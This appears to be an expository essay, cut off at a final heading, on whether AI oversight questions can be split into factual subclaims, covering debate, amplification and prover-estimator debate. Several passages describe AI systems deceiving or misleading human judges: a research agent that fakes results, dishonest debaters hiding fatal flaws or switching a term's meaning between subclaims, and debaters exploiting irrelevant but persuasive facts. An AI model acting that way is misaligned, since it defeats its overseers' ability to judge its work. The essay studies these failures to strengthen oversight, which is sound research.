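# Splitting value-laden oversight questions into factual subclaims

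## What a value-laden question contains

Somebody has to judge whether the answers, plans and computer code that AI systems produce are any good. Developers use these judgments to train the systems further, and users rely on them when deciding whether to act on a system's advice. A judgment can be hard because the work is technical or because reasonable people want different things. In the second case, a better-informed judge may not help. Some researchers hope that AI systems could break such a judgment into smaller statements, most of them factual, and check those, so that people decide only what the facts leave open. How much that would achieve depends on what the judgment contains.

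### Overseers and what they judge

An *overseer* is the person who judges an AI system's output, or a model trained to stand in for that person. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, an overseer's effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. Detection gets harder as AI systems improve. This problem is usually called *scalable oversight*, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, emphasizes that human oversight is limited and that training has to make good use of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)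 gives both definitions and reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The evidence on these methods therefore comes mostly from experiments.

A *value-laden question* is one whose answer depends partly on what is good, fair or important. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, give the example of a nuclear power plant. Scientists can predict how likely the plant is to malfunction, but judging whether that risk is acceptable requires values. Elliott and Richards also warn that philosophers use "value-laden" in at least four senses, since values may motivate, justify or cause a choice, or be affected by it. Justification is the sense that matters for oversight. A question is value-laden in this sense if an overseer cannot defend a verdict on it without appealing to some value, regardless of what the overseer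 felt when reaching it.

Overseers of general-purpose assistants often meet value-laden questions. When somebody asks whether to take a new job or how to handle a conflict with a friend, any reply reflects certain values, as Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) points out. In an earlier study, Anthropic classed about 44% of 700,000 conversations with Claude models as subjective.

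People also disagree about which replies are best. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of a set of prompts where the ideal behaviour may be subjective. A model ranked the same replies by the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone on some of these topics.

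The same project asked participants what they wanted from a reply, and their answers show that a single judgment can mix facts and values. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that people wrote or rated for 986 prompts, including one on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted the reply to cite data from real pilot schemes, which an overseer can look up and check. They did not want it to hint that poorer people are lazy, which is a matter of respect. They also wanted it to treat the possible loss of work incentives as a serious consideration. Economists can study whether incentives fall, but how much room the reply should give to the possibility is a choice of emphasis that evidence alone does not settle.

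### Facts and values in one rating

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) noted early that whether one action or outcome is "better or worse" than another has both factual and value-laden components. A common way to train AI on human values is to ask people a very large number of these questions and train a model on the answers. The paper's sample statements were "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain". A meteorologist can confirm the first. A botanist could test the second, even though it contains the word "good". The third reports a taste, but a survey could establish that many people have it, whether or not the surveyor shares it. A rater who marks all three as good things for an AI to say gives the same signal each time.

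"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" argues that values are entangled with so many facts that "we cannot cleanly separate facts from values" when building machine-learning models. For example, a model must recognise gender to apply a rule that mentions it, and Buolamwini and Gebru found commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men and on up to 34% of black women. A fair rule could therefore produce an unjust outcome because of a factual mistake. This example concerns the concepts a model learns, so it does not show that a written argument cannot be split into factual and value subclaims. It does give a reason to expect that some factual subclaims will still contain value judgments and some value subclaims will still depend on facts.

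Irving and Askell also listed reasons people answer such questions badly. People have cognitive and ethical biases and lack specialist knowledge, some questions need more thinking than anyone has time for, and the right answer may depend on the customs of a particular community. Irving and Askell expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even if all these limits were removed, a hypothetical condition that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. An overseer can therefore make mistakes that better information would correct, and can also disagree with someone else when neither is mistaken.

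Ratings that differ because of values can look the same as ratings that differ because of mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that when raters weigh accuracy, concision, empathy and tone differently, their disagreement reflects plural values rather than error. That is often right, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes replies in which a model clearly failed, merely repeating the user's words. Annotators scored these replies 1 on one occasion and 47 or 91 on another, most likely because they had not read carefully. Among the paper's categories of inconsistent rating, wavering over a real question of value was the rarest. False beliefs also make feedback unreliable. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* warns that when an evaluator misunderstands what an AI system did, a developer who takes the feedback at face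 value will infer the wrong values from it. A rating alone is therefore poor evidence of what the rater cares about, which is one reason to ask separately for the factual and value judgments behind it.

### What Hume's point implies

The best-known argument for keeping the parts distinct comes from the philosopher David Hume, who observed that moral writers move from statements about what *is* to conclusions about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* sets out, no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Interpreters disagree about which inferences Hume ruled out. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* says he ruled out deduction, whereas Qu, in *Laying Down Hume’s Law*, argues that he excluded every form of inference from "is"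 to "ought". Others think that a person who already has moral concepts may reach some moral conclusions from facts about how character traits affect people's feelings. For an overseer, the dominant reading implies that checking facts will never produce a verdict by itself, because a verdict also needs at least one evaluative premise. Facts still matter, since two people who want the same thing can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what will bring it about, and a fact can then settle the matter. The evaluative premise may also be modest and uncontroversial. If a policy saved lives and had no drawbacks, the missing premise would be that saving lives is good, which few would dispute. The dominant reading does not guarantee that every statement can be classed as either factual or evaluative. As the philosopher Francis Snare observed, on this reading Hume simply assumes that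 purely factual statements are not themselves evaluative.

### Five types of premise

Fact and value are too coarse a pair for the work of splitting, because statements on the factual side need different kinds of checking. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer a finer scheme. They used a group of language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, and sorted each premise into one of five types:

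- A *current fact* is something the speaker believes to be true already. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that technological breakthroughs have always met with countermeasures.
- A *forecast* is a belief about what will be true. LeCun expects that AI systems built to persuade people will find themselves talking to those people's own AI assistants.
- A *causal belief* links a cause to a consequence: such an assistant will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
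- A *definition* fixes what something counts as. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats permanent control of a superintelligence as a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with perpetual motion.
- An *evaluation* says what is desirable. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human interaction to the artificial kind.

Similar schemes are much older. Classical rhetoric sorted claims into existence, definition, cause, value and action. Charney (2024), in *Stasis moving people to action*, describes this sequence as a guide to building persuasive arguments. Debating handbooks distinguish propositions of fact, value and policy, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) still uses that division to classify online arguments. Both older schemes have a category for recommendations. Koçak and colleagues do not need one because they treat a recommendation as a conclusion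 that the five types support.

The types matter because disagreements over them are resolved in different ways. Koçak and colleagues suggest that accumulating evidence can update forecasts and research can narrow causal disputes, while disagreements over definitions and evaluations call for translation, reframing or negotiation. Speakers also leave definitions and evaluations unstated most often. In the podcast arguments, 42.5% of evaluations and 39.7% of definitions were implicit, against about 9% of current facts and 5% of forecasts. An overseer who splits up only the explicit claims in an argument will therefore miss many of the value judgments behind it. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models inferred the unstated premises by assuming that each speaker was making a coherent case, but two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

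### An illustration: the speed limit

A constructed example, purely illustrative, shows the types at work on a single question. An AI system advises a city to cut the speed limit on its main roads from 50 to 30 km/h, and the overseer must say whether the advice is good. The verdict rests on at least these premises:

| Premise type | In the speed-limit case | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | How many people die on the main roads each year now | Police and hospital records |
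| Causal belief | How far deaths fall when traffic slows down | Studies of roads where speeds have changed |
| Forecast | How many hours of travel the lower limit will add | Traffic models beforehand, measurements afterwards |
| Definition | What counts as a "safe" road | Agreement on how to use the word |
| Evaluation | How much travel time a prevented death is worth | No measurement; somebody has to judge |

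A larger judgment can be split into smaller statements, called its *subclaims*. "Slower traffic would halve the deaths on these roads" is a factual subclaim, because whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of cars. The *evaluative remainder* is what the overseer still has to decide once every factual subclaim has an answer. In this example, that is mainly the last row of the table, which a simple break-even calculation can turn into one number for the overseer to accept or reject.

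The definition of "safe" is hard to classify. One traffic engineer may call a road safe if it has fewer deaths than similar roads elsewhere, and another only if a child can cross it alone. Each standard includes a view about how much danger is tolerable, so "These roads are not safe" is a mixed claim, one that looks empirical but contains a value judgment. The table also omits a causal belief. A lower speed limit saves lives only if drivers slow down, so the advice depends on a belief about obedience and enforcement that the AI system may never have mentioned.

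Suppose two overseers reject the advice. One thinks drivers will ignore the new signs. The other expects drivers to comply and accepts every estimate of lives saved, but still thinks the added hours outweigh that benefit. Their ratings are identical, but a trial on a few streets could change only the first overseer's mind.

### The proposal as a chain of steps

Several methods aim to exploit this difference, among them debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before an overseer, and amplification, in which AI systems answer the easier parts of a hard question. For value-laden questions, the proposal comes down to five steps:

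1. **Choose the subquestions.** Somebody, or some AI system, decides what the verdict on the speed limit depends on. The list might stop at deaths and travel time, or go on to noise, bus timetables and who pays the fines.
2. **Sort them.** Each subquestion goes to the factual side or the evaluative side, and words like "safe" have to go somewhere.
3. **Check the factual ones.** AI systems gather the records, weigh the studies and run the traffic models, and the overseer relies on the results.
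4. **Recombine.** The separate answers go back together into a picture of what the city would gain and lose.
5. **Decide the remainder.** The overseer judges whether the gain is worth the loss.

An overseer who knows nothing about traffic engineering could still give a sound verdict, because in the third step the AI systems would supply the missing knowledge and do the heavy thinking that Irving and Askell worried about. People who will never agree on what an hour is worth could at least stop arguing about the number of deaths. But this assumes that values enter only at the fifth step. If the list of subquestions leaves out the burden on bus passengers, or one engineer's idea of "safe" is sorted as a plain fact, then part of the value judgment has been made before the overseer begins.

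## How debate and amplification would split the question

Researchers at OpenAI proposed both debate and amplification in 2018 as ways to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Each splits a question into parts, with rules for who picks the subquestions, who checks them and how the results are combined. Neither has a step for separating facts from values, so unless someone adds one, both handle a preference the same way as a measurement.

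### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game for two AI systems and a human judge:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing".
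5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes both systems to win more often.

After training, a user can take the answer given in the second step and skip the argument. To save human time, a model trained to predict people's verdicts could judge most of the training debates. The method depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent trying to win will expose any lie.

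The standard example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer to the judge, who is also the traveller, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

Irving and Askell retold the story a year later in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* and added a second way it could go. The debater for Alaska objects that Bali is far too hot, and the other replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The first debater tries once more, saying that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and loses when the second points out that it is January. Sorting the claims in both versions gives a mixture:

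| Claim | Fact or preference | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bali is a better choice than Alaska | Preference, resting on facts | The traveller's own ranking, once informed |
| The passport won't arrive in time | Fact (a forecast) | Processing times and the departure date |
| Expedited service takes two weeks | Fact | The passport office |
| Bali is far too hot | Both | Weather records, then the traveller's tolerance for heat |
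| The traveller prefers too hot to too cold | Preference | The traveller |
| Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer | Both | Weather records, then the traveller's idea of "pleasantly" |
| It is January | Fact | A calendar |

In the passport version, the facts about paperwork matter only because the traveller already preferred Bali for its warmth. That preference decided the contest, but neither debater had to mention it. The dispute looks purely factual because every statement after the opening answers concerns paperwork.

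In the second version, a debater states the preference. "You prefer too hot to too cold" is phrased as a fact about the traveller, who is also the judge and so can confirm or deny it. Irving and Askell write mainly about one person's values because they consider even this case hard. But a speed limit affects drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians, and "you prefer fewer deaths to faster trips" may be true of only some overseers.

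### One path as evidence for the whole tree

The full case for Bali is a tree of every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply. Irving and Askell drew part of it, with branches for jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour. The judge sees only one path through this tree, but that path can be informative because either debater could have taken the argument elsewhere. The debater for Alaska would have argued about jet lag if that could win, so a loss over the passport suggests that jet lag would have lost too. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about who is better, even without being able to evaluate any of the moves. This inference about a debate requires that the debaters are about equally strong and can foresee which arguments will win.

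Irving and colleagues make this precise with a small formula. Let *H(q, x, y)* equal 1 if the judge, faced with question *q*, sides with Alice after her statement *x* and Bob's reply *y*. With best play, Alice wins this two-move debate exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H(q, x, y)* = 1,

which means that she has some statement that survives every possible reply. The judge evaluates one statement and one reply, yet the outcome carries information about all the replies Bob could have made. If the number of moves may grow with the size of the question, best play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after an astronomical time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge makes no errors.

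*H* stands for whatever the judge would conclude, which depends partly on the judge's values. The two overseers who rejected the lower speed limit would lead the debate to different questions. For the one who doubts that drivers will obey the limit, it would narrow to evidence about compliance. For the other, it would narrow to whether the added hours outweigh the lives saved, which no one can look up. If a third overseer who cares less about travel time judged the same debaters arguing from the same facts, the other side would win. A single path is therefore evidence about how one particular judge would evaluate the tree.

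Narrowing also works less well when a judgment depends on adding up considerations, none of which is decisive alone, as many judgments do. Under these rules a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's claims. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could state a summary of all the considerations and the other could challenge any item in it. They expect this to work perfectly when the items combine by a simple operation such as addition, and are unsure about other cases. Deaths, hours and noise can't be added until somebody has given each a weight. Irving and Askell's tree already contains weights, since several replies dismiss an objection as insignificant, or insignificant compared to the length of the trip.

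The rules allow a debater to argue that the question has no confident answer, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and the judge should reward this argument if it succeeds. An overseer could learn from such a debate that the verdict depends on a trade-off the debaters cannot settle. But if judges accept this argument too easily, debaters will make it about every question.

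### Amplification

In amplification, a person splits the question and the AI system answers the parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person *H* and the system *X*. *H* writes several subquestions, one at a time, and a copy of *X* answers each. *H* then uses the subanswers to answer the original question. The team of one person and several copies, written Amplify<sup>H</sup>(*X*), should do somewhat better than *X* alone, so *X* trains on the team's answers.

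At first *X* answers at random, so *H* is in effect working alone. *X* soon learns to imitate the simple answers *H* can give unaided. *H* can then pass simple questions to *X* and use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which *X* learns to answer in turn. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described this as building up a tree. One model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who has the first model's help, and so on, until the final model stands in for a large tree of people working together.

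Applied to the speed limit, a small decomposition might look like this, with each leaf question marked by type:

**Should the city cut the limit on its main roads from 50 to 30 km/h?**

- How many deaths would the lower limit prevent?
  - How many people die on these roads each year? (*current fact*)
  - How much would drivers actually slow down? (*forecast*)
  - How far do deaths fall when traffic slows by that much? (*causal belief*)
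- How much travel time would it cost?
  - How many people use the roads, and by what means? (*current fact*)
  - How much longer would each kind of trip take? (*forecast*)
  - Does a bus passenger's lost hour count the same as a driver's? (*evaluation*)
- Would the roads then count as safe? (*definition, with an evaluation inside it*)
- How much travel time is a prevented death worth? (*evaluation*)

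Five of the eight leaves are factual, and an AI system could do most of the work on them. The last leaf is the trade-off that the proposal would leave to the overseer. The question about the bus passenger also involves a value judgment, but it belongs to a branch that otherwise consists of traffic counts and arithmetic, so a copy of *X* would answer it along with the rest. *H* would then receive a single figure for hours lost that already includes a judgment about whose hours matter.

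Christiano and colleagues' own example, a sketch of how to compare two designs for a public transit system, has a leaf of this kind. The branch on how to trade immediate costs against distant ones has three leaves, which are interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and "our intrinsic time preferences". An economist could estimate the first two from market data. The third is how much people care about the future for its own sake.

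Christiano and colleagues write that combining subanswers usually involves both facts and value judgments, such as how to compare different benefits and which risks to accept. They see this as a reason to keep a person in the process, because no outside measure defines a good answer and the goal is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers. But they also hope that *X* will learn these value judgments as it learns to make decisions, and will eventually help with the combining. A second model, trained to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines answers, already stands in for *H* during most of the training. The value judgments therefore start with a person and gradually pass to models that imitate that person, so keeping them with people would require changing the procedure.

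In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification only on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. *X* learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a system trained directly on the right answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. The researchers noted that results on such puzzles don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes early work on that problem by the AI safety organisation Ought. In its Factored Cognition project, teams of people imitated amplification by splitting up questions and reassembling the answers.

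In the ideal case, amplification could solve the same class of problems as debate, PSPACE. But amplification relies on *H* to think of the right subquestions, while debate gives the opponent an incentive to find the weak point, which helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to search.

### What the proposers say about values

Irving and colleagues contrast moral questions with a simple game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel. For example, the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar then needs another lie, and the dispute narrows until a single pixel can settle it. In informal play,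 the honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues concede that one can easily believe debate works for cats and dogs and still be sceptical that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether arguments will move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments".

The word "wrong" limits this doubt to judges who are biased and ought to change position, and the tests that the proposers suggest concern the same case. Irving and Askell, for example, propose debates about whether to call back a job applicant, using résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white or African American. Researchers can run this test without knowing whom the employer should hire, because most people agree that the name should not matter. Such an experiment could show that debate helps people live up to a value they already hold. It could not show what debate does when two judges hold different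 values, neither is mistaken, and there is no decisive fact for a debater to reveal.

Irving and Askell are more cautious than the 2018 papers. They doubt that facts and values separate cleanly inside a machine-learning model, and they expect debate to magnify the judge's existing inclinations. Debate may reduce a judge's bias if the judge is willing to correct it, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed rewards debaters for confirming it. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, they would have the AI system choose an action that is reasonable either way, or return the matter to human deliberation. In the speed-limit case, both sides might accept a six-month trial on a few streets.

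The most detailed argument for relying on debate leaves out value judgments. It appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The paper restricts the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements".

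This can reasonably be read as prudence, because a safety case has to hold only for the setting it describes, and a narrower setting is easier to defend. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to average out during training, but a systematic error would teach the system to exploit it. They expect moral and emotional bias to be less common in AI research than elsewhere, but still regard good human input as one of the hardest parts of the case. UK AISI's alignment team, in its research agenda, also treats human input as a gap that empirical work, including cognitive science, can help fill.

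The structure of the argument suggests that by excluding value judgments, Buhl and colleagues also concede that their argument cannot handle them. They define honesty as giving correct answers. To define "correct" where nobody can check directly, they imagine a process that would expand every possible argument and consult simulated human judges on every path, which would take too much computation to run. They assume that its outputs would mostly be true, and aim to show that debate reproduces them with far less computation. If the question is how many hours a life is worth, different sets of judges would lead the process to different answers, even if no judge made an error. Better judges would not fix this, because the argument needs a single correct answer for debate to approximate. Their list of open problems includes systematic human error, but not how to bring value judgments back in.

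The exclusion is also hard to enforce. One version of the system in the sketch advises developers on prioritising research directions, which requires judging what is important. Monitors are supposed to keep questions within scope, so somebody has to sort value-laden questions from the others before the debate begins, but the sketch does not describe how.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

Debate can also fail when every part of a question is factual. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error nobody could find. They named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

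Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A standard test quickly shows that it has prime factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims: there is no prime factor below some number, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but to say which, they would have to work out where a factor lies, and doing that repeatedly would amount to factoring the number. If the debate moves into one half, the dishonest debater splits it again. Almost every piece the judge examines will be true.

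Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool anyone for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different. In the physics debates the difference was much harder to see. In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After enough rounds the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two honest trees that the researchers published, less than half of the argument took around 30 claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest side.

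One remedy would be to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system reached its answer by a short route. Debate avoids this length by following only one path through the argument, so it may miss a flaw on another path. Barnes and Christiano think the problem limits amplification too. If one subanswer in a thousand is false and nobody can tell which, the person combining them will rely on the false one.

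For the speed limit, suppose an AI system argues that the change would add very little travel time, based on separate estimates for 400 junctions. The opposing system has evidence from a similar city that the total is far too low, but each estimate looks reasonable. The overseer then weighs lives against far too few hours, so the verdict can be wrong by the overseer's own standards even if the value judgment is careful and sincere.

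### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply to this problem, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), no longer requires the honest opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, Bob gives new estimates, and Alice earns points if they move in the direction she predicted. In the last round, her prediction is checked against human judgment instead. Alice therefore gains nothing from confusing everyone unless she can say where Bob is wrong.

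Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that each has a 25% chance of being false and that one of them surely is, so he can reject the conclusion without locating the error. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate for it is only 25 percentage points off. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 6 points. Since she cannot tell the true subclaims from the false one, she cannot reliably exploit even these small errors.

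An honest Alice has a harder time than before, because Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving many of its parts a slightly low probability. The guarantee for her therefore assumes that the AI system can correctly answer every subquestion in its own decomposition, and that the decomposition is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the parts cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, a decomposition is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. A chain of ten claims that must all be true has *ρ* = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to flip to overturn that majority, so *ρ* = 4.

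Under both assumptions, an honest prover scores at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, where *d* is the depth of the splitting. A dishonest prover cannot do much better than that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, whether or not its arguments are stable. The protocol may therefore reject a true but delicate argument, but it should not reward a false one on average. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. This section gives the corrected definition.

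The result is a proof about incentives, and using it to build a working system raises several problems. It holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any one question can still be wrong. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, by a factor of about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few subclaims. The proof also shows only that a good Bob of limited size exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training would have to produce him in some other way.

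A value-laden question can still be stable. A verdict that depends on a single premise, such as the worth of an hour, has *ρ* = 1, because the verdict is wrong only as often as the premise is. *ρ* is higher for close calls. If only 52% of the drug studies were favourable, it would rise from 4 to 26, and the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. The policies people argue about are the sort on which many considerations nearly balance, so they would resemble the drug example.

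A larger obstacle is that the mathematics represents human judgment as an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each question. Bob's 60% probability on "drivers will slow down" can be checked against how drivers behave, but his 60% on "the added hours are worth it" can only be a prediction of what the judge will say. The theorem would then count an accurate forecast of one overseer's values as a correct answer.

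Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could also give the same term different meanings in different subclaims, so that each leaf passes inspection even though the whole argument is invalid. An AI system might call the roads safe in one branch because of their low death rate, and in another rely on "safe" meaning that a child can cross alone. A judge who sees only one of these leaves would not notice the switch. In an earlier variant of debate called *cross-examination*, a debater can expose the inconsistency by questioning a saved copy of the opponent, which does not know how the argument continued. Prover-estimator debate has no such check, and combining it with cross-examination remains an open problem.

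## How much of a value disagreement is about facts

Checking subclaims, by debate or any other method, can resolve a disagreement between overseers only if the disagreement depends on something an AI system could find out. For example, an AI system could investigate whether drivers would obey a lower speed limit, but its findings wouldn't settle whether the extra travel time is acceptable. If most value-laden disagreements are like the one about compliance, splitting questions into subclaims could resolve most of them. Philosophers have argued since the 1930s about how much of value disagreement is factual, mainly by asking what facts could settle in principle. More recently, researchers have tried to measure where people disagree in real arguments.

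### Ayer: moral arguments are about facts

The boldest claim for the power of facts comes from the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer held that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing that could be true or false. It expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. This seems to rule out moral argument, because two people who express different feelings do not contradict each other. The philosopher G. E. Moore had raised that objection against a related theory, and thought it obvious that people do argue about values. Ayer replied that they only appear to. His case has four steps:

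1. When people disagree about an action, each tries to show that the other has some fact wrong, such as the person's motive, the likely effects or the special circumstances.
2. They hope that anyone who accepts the facts will come to share their attitude.
3. This usually works, because people mostly argue with others who had the same moral education and live in the same society.
4. When it fails, they have no arguments left. They call the opponent's moral sense distorted, and in the end resort to abuse.

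Ayer also gave logic a role. Someone who condemns every action of a certain type must, to be consistent, condemn any particular action of that type, and whether an action is of that type is a question of fact. He challenged doubters to imagine a moral argument that does not reduce to logic or fact. The four steps do not depend on his theory of moral language, because someone who thinks that moral statements can be true could still accept that people argue about them by arguing about facts.

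Ayer's account works well for doubts about whether drivers will comply with the speed limit. Both sides want fewer deaths, so evidence that drivers obey new limits should bring them closer to agreement. An AI system might persuade other opponents in the same way. If everyone in the city condemns putting pedestrians at needless risk, the system would have to show that traffic at 50 km/h puts them at such risk.

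Ayer's argument depends mostly on its third step, which he supports only by observing that people who argue tend to have similar backgrounds. This is less likely to be true of the people who judge or use a general-purpose AI assistant, who may live in dozens of countries, than of neighbours arguing about their own street.

Even people with a common upbringing may still disagree once they agree on the facts, because they can share all their values and weigh them differently. The overseer who objects to the lost hours condemns needless deaths as much as anyone, and the planners who support the change dislike wasting people's time. Everyone agrees that lowering the limit saves lives and wastes time, and nobody has made a mistake of fact or logic, yet their verdicts differ. Ayer could reply that people who weigh lives and hours differently hold different systems of values. That would keep his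 account consistent, but far fewer people would then share a system of values, so the third step would fail much more often.

### Stevenson: disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson also thought that moral language expresses attitudes, but he thought people could still disagree about values. His 1941 essay, which opens the collection *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963), distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. People *disagree in belief* when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when two doctors give different causes for an illness. They *disagree in attitude* when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so they cannot both be satisfied. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in attitude, even if they agree about the food and the prices.

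It can be hard to tell from someone's behavior whether a disagreement is about facts or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats his example of a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong, or may know it is weak and want to give the novice a chance. An observer can't tell which from the move alone, and a low rating is ambiguous in the same way.

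Beliefs about people's attitudes can be true or false. If two analysts disagree over whether most voters will support a tax, a vote can show which of them is right, whatever either thinks of the tax. Similarly, people can accept an AI system's prediction of how an overseer will judge a trade-off and still disagree about the trade-off itself.

Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute. A union wants higher pay and the company refuses, so they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. In Stevenson's view, the attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. The company may correctly point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, but this is unlikely to change anyone's position. If the company agrees to the raise, the union will stop arguing about the cost of living, even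 if the two sides never agreed on it. But if they agree on every fact and the company still refuses, the dispute continues.

The speed-limit dispute has the same structure. Suppose the council adds faster buses to the plan, and the overseer who objected to the lost hours now supports it. The dispute is over, although nobody has established how many drivers will comply. If an AI system kept refining the compliance estimate, the result would no longer affect anyone's verdict.

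Agreement in belief brings agreement in attitude only when the attitudes depend on the beliefs. They often do, as when a child learns that a live coal burns and no longer wants to touch it. But this dependence is psychological, and logic does not guarantee it. Two people could share every belief, overlook no evidence, reason without error and still disagree because of temperament, early training or social position. Stevenson declined to estimate how often this happens. He thought it useful to assume that facts will settle a dispute, because people then look for differences in belief that they might otherwise miss, but he found no evidence that the assumption is true.

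This supports splitting an oversight question even when nobody can predict whether the answers will produce agreement. Overseers who rate advice separately especially need the split, because they may disagree in belief or attitude without ever meeting, and so have no chance to ask what each other's verdicts depend on.

Stevenson's account is weakest on which facts ought to count. On his view, a belief is relevant if it is likely to change somebody's attitude. Suppose the main campaigner for the lower limit is an unpopular politician. Telling people so might turn many of them against it, and by Stevenson's standard that fact would be as relevant as the number of deaths. He did distinguish reasoning from non-rational methods such as stirring oratory, but that does not separate good reasons from bad ones when both are true statements of fact. This matters for debate between AI systems, because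 a debater trained to win will look for whatever true statement moves the judge. Two overseers might agree because the same irrelevant fact influenced both. To rule this out, somebody has to decide which facts should influence a verdict, and that decision is partly evaluative.

### Sen: basic and non-basic judgments

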